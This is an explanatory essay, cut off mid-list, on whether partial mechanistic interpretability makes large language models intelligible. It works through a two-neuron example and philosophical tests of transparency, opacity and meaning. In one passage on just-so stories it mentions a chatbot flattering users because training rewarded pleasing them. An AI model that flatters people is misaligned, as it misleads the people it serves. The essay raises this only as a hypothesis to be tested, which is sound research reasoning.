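# Does partial interpretability of an AI model make the model intelligible?

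## What a neural network contains and what reading it could mean

An AI model is partially interpretable when researchers have tested descriptions of some, but not all, of its parts or behaviours. Nobody has yet got further than this with a large language model. A model is intelligible when people can understand the whole of it well enough to explain and anticipate what it does. People disagree about whether partial interpretability is enough to make a large language model intelligible. A related question, raised in a US legal dispute, is whether people can read a model's internals the way they read a text.

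### Weights, activations and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes a list of numbers as input and processes them in stages called layers, each passing its results to the next. A neuron, or hidden unit, is one part of a layer. It multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output is called its activation. Weights stay the same after training, while activations are computed for each input and vary with it.

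Training sets the weights. Engineers choose the layout of the layers (the architecture), a set of examples, and a loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct ones. If the correct answer is 3 and the network gives 2.7, the squared-error loss is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A training program averages the loss over many examples, calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the average, makes those changes, and repeats the process. Engineers design this process but do not choose the final weights, and training does not produce an explanation of them.

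### Tokens and the residual stream

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic task is to predict the next token in a text. Its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 2.3 if it was one tenth.

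The model begins by replacing each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that can run from hundreds of entries in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then computes two updates to that list. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, is a small network of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name to the fact that each layer adds to its input and does not replace it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the sum is:

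stream after layer L = embedding + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer L)

If the stream were two numbers wide, an embedding of (1, 0), an attention output of (0, 2) and an MLP output of (−1, 1) would add up to (0, 3). After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix and "writes" to it when it later adds something back, but neither word implies comprehension.

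Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component contributed to a prediction. Elhage and colleagues showed, for instance, that the direct path from the embedding to the output, skipping every layer, can only represent which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". But many neurons share the stream's dimensions. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model there are 100 neurons upstream for every dimension. This is one reason researchers suspect superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations.

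### What mechanistic interpretability tries to do

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into "human-understandable algorithms". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, requires the analysis to deal with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. A typical intervention is ablation, in which researchers switch off or replace part of the network to see what changes. A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable step of the computation.

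In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares a neural network's weights to a compiled computer program, its architecture to the processor that runs the program, its activations to the contents of memory, and its neurons or feature directions to variables. A programmer learns little from a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight makes sense only to someone who understands the activations it connects.

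A reverse engineer working on an ordinary program is trying to recover source code that somebody wrote before it was compiled. The analogy to reading a neural network is limited because, as the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out, training goes directly from the objective to the parameters, with nothing like source code in between. Researchers still hope to produce something like source code, but it would be their own description of the network, and they would need to test its accuracy without an original to compare it with.

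### A network with two hidden neurons

A very small case makes it possible to check everything by hand. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

output = h1 + h2

On the input (5, 2), h1 is 3, h2 is 0 and the output is 3. On (2, 5), h1 is 0, h2 is 3 and the output is again 3. Whichever input is larger, the network computes the distance between them.

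Now multiply both weights into h1 by 4 and divide its output weight by 4.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from x1 and x2 into h1 | 1, −1 | 4, −4 |
| Weights from x1 and x2 into h2 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Output weights of h1 and h2 | 1, 1 | 1/4, 1 |
| Activation of h1 on (5, 2) | 3 | 12 |
| Activation of h2 on (5, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Output on (5, 2) | 3 | 3 |

Three of the six weights and one activation have changed, but the output has not. The output stays the same for every other input too, because max(0, 4z) always equals 4 × max(0, z), and the output weight of 1/4 cancels the factor. Any positive number would work in place of 4. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, use this freedom for every neuron in a ReLU network of any size. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that swapping the neurons of a layer,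 along with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. Elhage and colleagues observe that in a transformer, one could similarly rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behaviour.

So the 4 in the rescaled network has no meaning by itself, and it doesn't show that x1 matters more than before. The product of the weights along each route from input to output stays the same. For example, the route from x1 through h1 gives 1 × 1 in the original network and 4 × 1/4 in the rescaled one. But there are far too many of these products to read in place of the weights. Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number of routes in ResNet18, an image network of modest size, at around 10^53. They also found that the scale of the weights affects further training. By choosing a good rescaling before training, they reached the usual accuracy on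 a standard image benchmark in 1.5 times fewer passes through the data.

### Inspecting weights, interpreting parts, understanding the whole

Discussions of whether people can "look inside" a model often conflate three claims: that people can inspect its weights, that researchers can interpret some of its parts, and that people can understand it as a whole. All three are true of the two-neuron network, so it is a convenient example for showing how they differ.

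Inspecting the weights means having the six numbers. For a large model whose developer has published the weights, anyone with enough disk space can do the equivalent. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) calls such open-weight models transparent for this reason, but it defines interpretability separately, as the extent to which humans can directly understand a model's internal structure and mechanisms. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start from this gap in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*. Researchers have every weight and every elementary operation of a trained network, they note, and can compute any activation they like. In that sense the description is complete, "and yet, neither we, nor anyone we know" grasps how the processing works. Philosophical work on machine learning has found the same gap in training. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine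 Learning* (2026), even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how the network learns, so opacity cannot be only a matter of restricted access.

Interpreting a part means saying what it does and testing that claim. A fair description of h1 is that it measures how far x1 exceeds x2 and is zero otherwise. If so, ablating h1 (setting it to zero) should make the answer for (5, 2) wrong and leave the answer for (2, 5) unchanged. When h1 is ablated, the output for (5, 2) drops to 0 and the output for (2, 5) remains 3. A researcher could establish this without looking at h2. The claim that h1 grows in proportion to the excess also holds after the rescaling, but the claim that h1 equals the excess holds only for the original weights.

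Understanding the whole network means knowing that it computes a distance. Someone who knows this can predict that (100, 40) will give 60 and explain why swapping the inputs makes no difference. The whole is easy to work out from the parts here, because there are only two and the network adds their outputs. Elhage and colleagues gained a good understanding of transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, but GPT-3, the large model of the time, had 96 layers, and they said they were very far from fully reverse engineering such models. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write in a later survey that most research covers fragments of the task and falls short of a holistic understanding. Another survey, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), finds only partial explanations, for processes simpler than a model's high-level abilities.

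Lillicrap and Kording doubt that more work alone will supply the missing step. They think people understand a thing only when they have a compact description of it. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any list of rules leaves out others that still carry a good deal of information. A network that recognises objects or uses language has absorbed many facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns carry them, and these facts do not follow from a few principles. Olah is more hopeful about size. A compiled operating system is also enormous, yet people often come to understand one, because the code is a finite description of what the system does on endlessly varied inputs.

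Neither position rules out the other. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and they wrote before most of the current methods existed. Olah says his comparison depends on researchers being able to divide the activations into pieces that make sense independently. Programmers divide memory into variables when they write an operating system, but nobody does this for a neural network, so researchers have to find out whether training produces such a division.

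### How interpretability can be partial

Interpretability can fall short in several respects, and a method can do well in one and badly in another. The simplest measure is the share of parts that have a description. Someone who has described h1 but not h2 has covered half of the hidden neurons.

The share of behaviour explained is a different quantity, and it depends on the choice of inputs as much as on the network. Suppose that nine inputs in ten are (5, 2) and the tenth is (2, 5). With h2 switched off, the network gets nine answers right and outputs 0 instead of 3 on the tenth, for an average squared error of 0.9. With both neurons off, the squared error is 9 on every input. Barez and colleagues list a measure called loss recovery, which is the fraction of the error caused by ablation that the described part removes. Here it is (9 − 0.9) / 9, or 90%. If the two inputs were equally common,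 loss recovery would be 50% for the same description of the same neuron.

In large models the two shares can differ much more. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) estimates that a minimal core of just 0.1% of a model can form the basis of a prediction. From 1% of the model upwards, further components refine the prediction until it matches the model's output probabilities in full detail. A circuit that makes up a fraction of a percent of the model may therefore account for the rough prediction but miss most of what shapes the finer probabilities. Other parts of the model may also do the same job as the circuit. Barez and colleagues give the example of an MLP that retrieves facts about Paris. An experiment can show that the MLP contributes to the answer without showing whether other components do the same.

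Descriptions also vary in precision. One could say that h1 responds when x1 is large, that it is active when x1 exceeds x2, or that it equals x1 − x2 when that is positive and zero otherwise. The first description fails on (9, 10), where x1 is large but h1 is 0. The second predicts whether h1 is active but not how strongly. Only the third lets someone calculate the output. Many people would find the looser descriptions easier to remember, and they would be good enough for some purposes.

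Finally, it matters who can use a description. Barez and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's utility by how much more often people predict a model's behaviour correctly with it than without it. If they are right 60% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, its utility is 25 percentage points. The survey also allows that a network may consistently use concepts people have no words for, and no verbal explanation of those would score well.

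Other AI models may be able to use information in a network's weights that people cannot. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cites results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which worked directly on raw weights. Astra named the game that a small network plays, repaired a failing control network by changing 3.5% of its weights, and raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. The paper's own experiment gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image networks as plain text, with no way to run the networks. Opus recovered some real structure, but the results suggested that it was recognizing familiar patterns, and there was no evidence that it could trace the computation of an arbitrary network. This does not count against the Astra results, because the two models are different,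 and a successful repair is harder to explain as pattern recognition than a correct name is. Still, people may understand the repaired network no better than before unless Astra can also explain the change in terms they can check.

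## Tests for understanding a system

Whether people understand a network better after someone repairs it depends on what counts as understanding. Computer scientists and philosophers of science have proposed several tests, and a network can pass one and fail another. Philosophers devised most of theirs for computer simulations or theories in physics, so applying them to a language model takes some care.

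### Following every calculation

Many papers call a model interpretable without explaining the word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divided interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which gives people useful information about a prediction but may not show how the model made it. A diagnosis program that points to similar past patients offers a post-hoc explanation. Lipton defined three tests for transparency, one for the whole model, one for its parts and one for its training algorithm.

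The test for the whole model is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, go through every calculation behind a prediction. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition restrict the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. The two-neuron network passes because it needs only six multiplications and a few additions. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token. Someone who did one multiplication a second without a break would take about 5,500 years to produce a single token, and someone a thousand times faster would take five and a half years.

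A large model can also make each prediction in a few steps. A balanced decision tree with a million end points reaches any one of them after about 20 yes-or-no questions, so a person could follow each prediction without understanding the whole tree. Lipton argues that no family of models is inherently interpretable, because a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a small neural network.

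Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that tracing one input to its output does not make the whole model transparent. A program might have one path that anyone can trace, such as one leading to an error message, and otherwise be baffling. Similarly, someone who works through the input (5, 2) by hand and gets 3 may not know that (2, 5) also gives 3. Creel doesn't think requiring someone to trace every path would help, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. Nobody could know they had covered them all without already knowing how the parts fit together.

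Lipton's test for parts, decomposability, requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Even the two-neuron network has some trouble passing, because although each neuron is easy to explain, the rescaling showed that a single weight has no meaning by itself. Its inputs must also mean something, such as the positions of two points on a line, because Lipton excludes models with anonymous inputs. An explanation that seems intuitive may also be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. To pass, a large language model would need an explanation for each of its billions of weights.

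Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep learning, and even the two-neuron network lacks one. Rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, so the solution isn't unique. Training can also get stuck. If all the inputs are positive and both weights into h2 start at −1, h2 always outputs zero. No small change to its weights alters the loss, so training leaves h2 as it is, and h1 alone cannot compute the distance for every pair.

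These terms are still in use, but their meanings have changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes its definitions partly to Lipton, yet it calls a model algorithmically transparent when the mathematical process from input to output can be fully inspected. Any open-weight language model would meet that definition, but none would meet Lipton's. Lipton also remarks that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. People cannot trace a colleague's thinking neuron by neuron, and they rely on post-hoc explanations instead.

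### Opacity and its degrees

Philosophers have often approached understanding by defining opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible to know them all. This standard is strict, since one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. The two-neuron network is opaque to someone who has seen five of its six weights, but no longer opaque once they see the sixth. If every weight is a relevant element, a large language model is essentially opaque to humans.

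But it isn't clear that every weight is relevant. Beisbart (2021) presents this as a dilemma in *Opacity thought through*. Scientists can describe a climate simulation as a single computation that solves some equations, as a series of computations for successive times, or as an enormous number of additions. If the elements of the description are large, scientists can know them, and the simulation isn't opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Humphreys himself accepted that leaving out details can increase understanding.

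Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, keep Humphreys's definition but take the relevant elements of a neural network to be the robust patterns that sustain its behaviour and bear on somebody's goals. Researchers could then make a model less opaque without learning its individual weights. The drawback is that the same model may be opaque to a safety inspector and transparent to a customer who wants to know much less about it.

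Another way out of the dilemma, which Beisbart credits to Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, is to call a process opaque when people cannot check by hand that its steps are correct. The idea comes from debates about the four-colour theorem, whose proof relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. This definition works for a simulation because a simulation is supposed to solve particular equations. A trained network has no such equations, so checking its arithmetic would show only that the hardware had calculated correctly.

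Beisbart finds the hand-checking test too narrow and proposes a graded one, in which a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. On this definition, a good description of one part of a model can reduce opacity even if it leaves most of the model unexplained. However, Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from people's limitations, so difficulty for humans may not fully account for opacity.

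### Algorithm, structure and run

Creel divides transparency into three forms. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules a system uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run of the program, including the hardware and data used.

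For the two-neuron network, functional transparency means knowing that it subtracts the smaller input from the larger. Structural transparency means knowing that h1 handles pairs where x1 is larger, h2 handles pairs where x2 is larger, and the output neuron adds their outputs. The original and rescaled networks use the same algorithm but implement it with different weights.

A rounding error shows why it matters to understand the run as well. A common 32-bit number format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. If someone enters these two numbers on a computer that uses the format, the network outputs a distance of 0 instead of 1. They could not find out why from the algorithm or the weights. Creel gives a similar example from astronomy, where cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data.

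Creel argues that one form of transparency does not guarantee another. A researcher who traces every neuron's response to an image may still not know why the network classified it correctly, and so lack functional transparency. Creel is objecting to Humphreys, who expected that breaking a process into acceptable steps would also reveal its algorithm.

In Creel's terms, the gap Lillicrap and Kording described is a lack of functional transparency. Access to every activation of a language model gives researchers much of what they need for run transparency on a given prompt, but it doesn't show which algorithm the model learned. Creel considers one form of transparency worth having even without the others, and which form is most useful depends on the task. People need to know about the run to find a hardware fault, but they need to know something about the learned algorithm to anticipate how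 a model will treat a new kind of request.

### Seeing consequences without calculating

Physicists can often tell roughly what will happen before they calculate anything, and they rarely understand a theory by tracing every step of a calculation. For example, they can tell that heating a gas in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder. The philosopher Henk de Regt has turned this ability into a test. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they "can recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations", as quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding*.

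The criterion's reference to context matters because the theories that count as intelligible can change over time, as De Regt and Dieks (2003) concluded in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*. For example, Lord Kelvin thought that understanding something in physics meant being able to make a mechanical model of it, but quantum theory later made that standard unworkable. Scientists with different skills may also find different theories intelligible. The criterion is only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it may be intelligible in some other way.

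De Regt's test applies to theories, and a neural network is not a theory, so the test has to be applied to a description of the network. The description "it computes the distance between its inputs" does very well. It lets anyone see that adding 1,000 to both inputs will not change the output and that moving them apart will raise it. The list of six weights is equally accurate, but most people would have to calculate to get the same consequences from it. For a large model, researchers would need a description that lets them tell, without running the model, what kinds of answers it gives in what kinds of situations and where it is likely to fail.

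Intelligibility is not enough for understanding, because an intelligible theory can be wrong. De Regt says that people understand a phenomenon only if their explanation rests on an intelligible theory and is empirically adequate and internally consistent. The review objects that just-so stories, invented to fit what has already happened, seem able to meet all these conditions. This objection is serious for language models. Suppose someone says that a chatbot agrees with its users because training rewarded it for pleasing them. The story is easy to grasp, gives rough predictions and may fit every conversation so far. It could still be wrong about the cause, and an experiment on the model's internals or training would test it better than more conversations of the same kind.

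### Parts that produce a phenomenon

Biologists often explain a phenomenon by finding its mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of entities and activities "organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon". In blood circulation, the entities include the heart's chambers and valves, and the activities include contracting and closing. A list of parts is not enough to explain circulation, because the same chambers and valves arranged differently would not move blood around the body.

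Kästner and Crook want researchers to study neural networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would break a behaviour into simpler functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the system that may carry it out (localisation), and put the parts back together (recomposition). In the two-neuron case, a researcher could decompose "find the distance" into one function for each order of the inputs and localise the functions in h1 and h2. To recompose the network, the researcher would hand-code a new one with these functions and compare its outputs with those of the original.

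Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, notes that explanations usually end at components that a discipline treats as unproblematic. People who study networks, for example, do not normally explain how a transistor works. Even single neurons are often too small to be useful parts of an explanation, because their contribution to the network's behaviour is unclear when researchers study them one at a time.

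The parts needed for an explanation depend on the phenomenon. The neuron h1 is enough to explain why (5, 2) gives 3. Explaining why swapping the inputs makes no difference requires both neurons and the fact that they treat the two orders alike. The most useful part for explaining why adding 1,000 to both inputs makes no difference is the difference x1 − x2, rather than a neuron. h1 receives this difference as it is, and h2 receives it with its sign reversed. The same network can be correctly divided into steps that take the difference and then drop the sign, or into neurons that each handle one order.

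Williams and colleagues argue on similar grounds against what they call the "One True Decomposition". Interpretability researchers sometimes write as if each network had a single natural division into parts that better methods would reveal. In biology, a neuron's firing can be treated as a simple activity within one mechanism or as a phenomenon explained by its own mechanism of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Some decompositions would still be unacceptable. For example, an ablation would refute the claim that h1 handles the pairs in which x2 is larger.

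This view is in some tension with Kästner and Crook's main aim, a "holistic" explanation of a network's entire functional structure. They argue that society needs such explanations for safety, because people cannot use explanations of single predictions to work out how the system will behave in new situations. But if every mechanism is the mechanism of some phenomenon, a language model has as many mechanisms as there are phenomena to explain, and a holistic explanation would have to cover how they are related. Kästner and Crook make the task more manageable by allowing that an explanation can be useful without going all the way down to the parameters. They also treat decomposability as a matter of degree, which researchers must establish for each network by trying to decompose it.

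### Patterns that save work

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a test for whether a description that ignores most of a system's details picks out something real or is only a convenient fiction. Dennett imagines small pictures made of ten rows of 90 dots, with each row alternating ten black dots and ten white ones, like a bar code. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule takes far fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

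Suppose now that the printer makes mistakes and flips a share p of the dots at random. The sender can still send the rule and add a list of exceptions. Information theory gives the smallest average number of bits for the exceptions as 900 × H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With 1% of the dots wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits. With 25% wrong, it takes about 730, so the rule still saves some space. With 50% wrong, it takes all 900 and the pattern is gone. Geometry Matters reproduces a similar demonstration by Tyler Millhouse with image files of 65 kilobytes each. As the noise increases, the compressed files grow from 1 kilobyte to 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65.

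People often don't need to know the exceptions to a rule. Dennett describes two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work much harder for each prediction. Both do better than chance, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of them has found the real pattern. Which rule is better depends on how much money the errors lose and how much calculation the gambler can do.

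The two-neuron network contains a pattern by this standard, because the word "distance" replaces a table of outputs for all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Someone who believes that the output is x1 − x2 has also found a real but noisier pattern if x1 is usually larger.

Dennett's most elaborate example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. In principle, a huge arrangement of cells could work as a computer that plays chess. An observer who knew this could predict its next move by thinking about chess instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction would sometimes fail, because the program might play badly. People who predict a chatbot's reply by asking what a helpful assistant would write take a similar shortcut.

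A description of a large model can easily pass Dennett's test for a real pattern. It only has to predict the model's behaviour better than chance, with less computation than running the model. For example, "It usually answers in the language of the question" passes. But this is a pattern in behaviour, and people can use it without knowing anything about the internals. Dennett's opponent Jerry Fodor thought that a pattern of beliefs in someone's behaviour was real only if the brain's structures had a matching pattern. Dennett replies that an orderly pattern can arise from the combined effect of many small details, none of which resembles it. A researcher who describes a circuit is claiming that a pattern exists in the internals, and so needs evidence from the internals. Dennett's definition also allows for real patterns that no human will ever find, so a model could contain many of them and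 still be unintelligible.

### Whether understanding can be partial or rest on falsehoods

Jones's rule is useful although it is false in detail. Philosophers disagree about whether false descriptions can provide understanding. The answer matters for neural networks because almost every readable description of a large network leaves something out.

The idea that understanding comes in degrees is less controversial. According to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, the better someone can control a thing, or predict its behaviour when control is impossible, the better they understand it. By this measure, a person who can predict the two-neuron network's output only when x1 is larger partly understands the network. A weakness of the measure is that someone with a long record of past outputs could also make many correct predictions without knowing why the outputs occur.

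Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that science depends on "felicitous falsehoods", idealised models that are not true of anything but highlight features they share with real things. For example, the ideal gas model helps people understand real gases, even though no gas consists of dimensionless particles that never attract one another. De Regt similarly argues in *Scientific understanding* (2015) that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility, not truth, and that even fictional models can provide understanding.

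Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), is stricter about which falsehoods are harmless. Textbook derivations of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, may assume that molecules never collide. Strevens thinks this is acceptable because collisions make no difference to the law, and the false assumption is a way of showing readers that they can ignore them. An idealisation that distorted something the law depends on would be a mistake.

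Kareem Khalifa gives truth a larger role. He holds that understanding why something happens is essentially knowing a correct explanation of it. He and Emily Sullivan have argued that the false parts of an idealisation are only convenient and that any understanding comes from the true parts. On this view, the ideal gas model helps because people know that real gases behave approximately as it predicts under certain conditions, and that knowledge contains no falsehood.

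Strevens could accept the description "the output is x1 − x2" for pairs in which x1 is larger, because h2 contributes nothing to the output for those pairs. He could not accept it as an explanation of why swapping the inputs doesn't change the output, because that depends on h2. Khalifa would want people to know that the description holds only when x1 is at least as large as x2. Elgin might say that, even without that qualification, the description brings out a real feature of the network, its response to the difference between its inputs.

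In practice they would probably agree about a researcher who knows the limits of a simplified description. They differ most over someone who believes the description without knowing where it fails. That person can predict well for a long time and then, on the first pair in which x2 is larger, expect a negative number from a network that cannot produce one. Strevens's condition is especially useful for a language model, whose users constantly supply new kinds of input, because researchers can test it. If a description omits a part of the model, they can ablate that part and see whether the behaviour in question changes.

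The table sets the tests side by side. "All or nothing" means that a single gap is enough to fail.

| Test | What it requires | Two-neuron network | Can a model meet it in part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (Lipton) | A person can do the whole calculation in reasonable time | Passes | All or nothing, for a given time limit |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation | Neurons pass; single weights are doubtful | All or nothing |
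| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | People understand training and can give guarantees about it | Fails: no unique solution, and training can get stuck | In part: some guarantees may hold without others |
| Absence of epistemic opacity (Humphreys) | A person knows all the relevant elements | Passes for anyone who knows the weights and the rules | All or nothing |
| Low opacity (Beisbart) | It is easy to know and understand why outcomes arise | Passes | In part |
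| Functional transparency (Creel) | People know the algorithm | Passes: larger input minus smaller | In part: people may know only the general type of algorithm |
| Structural transparency (Creel) | People know how the code or weights carry out the algorithm | Passes | In part: people may know how some components work together |
| Run transparency (Creel) | People know what happened on a particular run | Depends on the hardware and number format | In part: one run at a time |
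| Intelligibility (de Regt) | Scientists can see a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation | Passes under the description "distance" | In part: a theory may cover only some behaviour |
| Mechanistic explanation (Kästner and Crook; Williams and colleagues) | People know which organised parts and activities produce a phenomenon | Passes, with different parts for different phenomena | In part: one phenomenon at a time |
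| Real pattern (Dennett) | Some description is more efficient than a full listing | Passes | In part: the saving can be large or small |

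## Tests for an artefact that can be read or that communicates

People can understand a thing without reading it, and the reverse is also true. In a temperate climate a tree usually adds one ring a year, so a forester can find the age of a felled trunk by counting its rings, and can often pick out dry years because their rings are narrow. The forester can reliably recover this information from the trunk, but nobody wrote it there. A borrower, on the other hand, may read every word of a loan agreement and still not see what will follow from a missed payment. Like the trunk, a network might pass every test for understanding and still not be something people can read, which matters in the US legal dispute over model weights.

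### Two senses of "means"

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, pointed out that "means" works differently in "Those spots mean measles" and the remark that three rings on a bus's bell mean the bus is full. The spots have natural meaning, which depends on how things are connected in the world. The rings have non-natural meaning, because the conductor uses them to tell the driver something.

Grice gave five tests for telling the two apart. To apply them to an image network, suppose researchers find a neuron that is active on almost every picture of a dog. They say that its activity means the picture shows a dog.

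| Test | Spots and measles | Bell and full bus | Neuron and dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the sign mean this and it still be false? | No: without measles, the spots didn't mean measles | Yes: the conductor may have made a mistake | Disputed |
| Does it follow that something "is meant by" the sign? | No | Yes | No |
| Did somebody mean this by it, or should they have? | No | Yes: the conductor | No |
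| Can the meaning go in quotation marks? | No | Yes: the rings mean "the bus is full" | Only as a researcher's label |
| Does a sentence starting "The fact that…" say the same thing? | Yes: the fact that he has spots means he has measles | No: it may be true, but it doesn't give the meaning of the rings | Yes |

The neuron gives the same results as the spots on most of the tests, but the first test is harder to apply. Suppose the neuron also activates on a picture of a badly lit horse. If its meaning is natural, it never meant "dog", only something like "dog or badly lit horse". But researchers often say in such cases that the neuron has misfired, which implies that it was wrong, and a natural sign cannot be wrong.

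The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a "functional" kind of meaning that allows for error without a speaker. As Feser (2010) explains it, when a faulty doorbell rings by itself, the ring still means that someone has pushed the button, because the doorbell's function is to signal this. People gave the doorbell that function, but Dretske thought there were natural functions too. Training might supply such functions in a network. It gave the dog neuron its weights because activity on dogs helped to lower the loss.

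Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's account does not derive real misrepresentation from natural relations, even with the help of learning. If the dog neuron responded to badly lit horses throughout training, for example, its history fits the function of detecting dogs, but it fits the function of detecting dogs and badly lit horses equally well. Under the second function, the neuron has made no error. Although the loss went up whenever the network called a horse a dog, people supplied the labels used to calculate it, so the standard of correctness came from outside the network, as it does for the doorbell. For a language model, the standard comes from text that people wrote.

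*Natural Meaning for Natural Language* points out that measuring instruments also fit Grice's division badly, because they display natural information in conventional symbols. A digital thermometer's reading of "20 °C" depends on the temperature much as spots depend on measles, but anyone who knows the symbols can read it. So an object can have a readable display even when nobody is speaking at that moment.

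Grice's own explanation of non-natural meaning relies on a speaker's intentions. A sign can regularly produce a belief without having this kind of meaning. People who see a man put on a tail coat may conclude that he is going to a dance, but the coat does not mean this in the way that the bell means the bus is full. Intending to produce the belief is not enough either. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder wants the detective to draw a conclusion, but has not told the detective anything.

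Even an open intention to produce an effect may not be enough for someone to mean something by an act. Grice imagines showing a husband a photograph of his wife being too familiar with another man, and compares this with drawing a picture of the same scene. The photograph would make the husband suspicious even if he had come across it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he thought the person who drew it was trying to inform him and wasn't just doodling. According to Grice, someone means something by an act, roughly, if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

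Nobody had an intention like this when a training program set the weights of the dog neuron. Grice allowed for looser cases, such as a traffic light's change to red, which means that cars must stop, although it would be odd to say that somebody meant this by the change. The dog neuron doesn't fit even this looser case, because nobody installed it as a signal to researchers in the way that someone installed the lights to instruct drivers.

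### Whether weights form a notation

A different way to test for readability is to look at how a set of signs is built, whoever produced them. Nelson Goodman did this in *Languages of Art* (1968), where he defined a notation as a system in which symbols and the things they stand for match one to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics* (2005) lists his conditions. Two concern the marks themselves:

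- Each mark belongs to no more than one character.
- It is always possible, in principle, to tell which character a mark belongs to.

The other three concern what the characters stand for:

- No character stands for more than one class of things.
- The classes that different characters stand for do not overlap.
- It is always possible to tell which character a given thing falls under.

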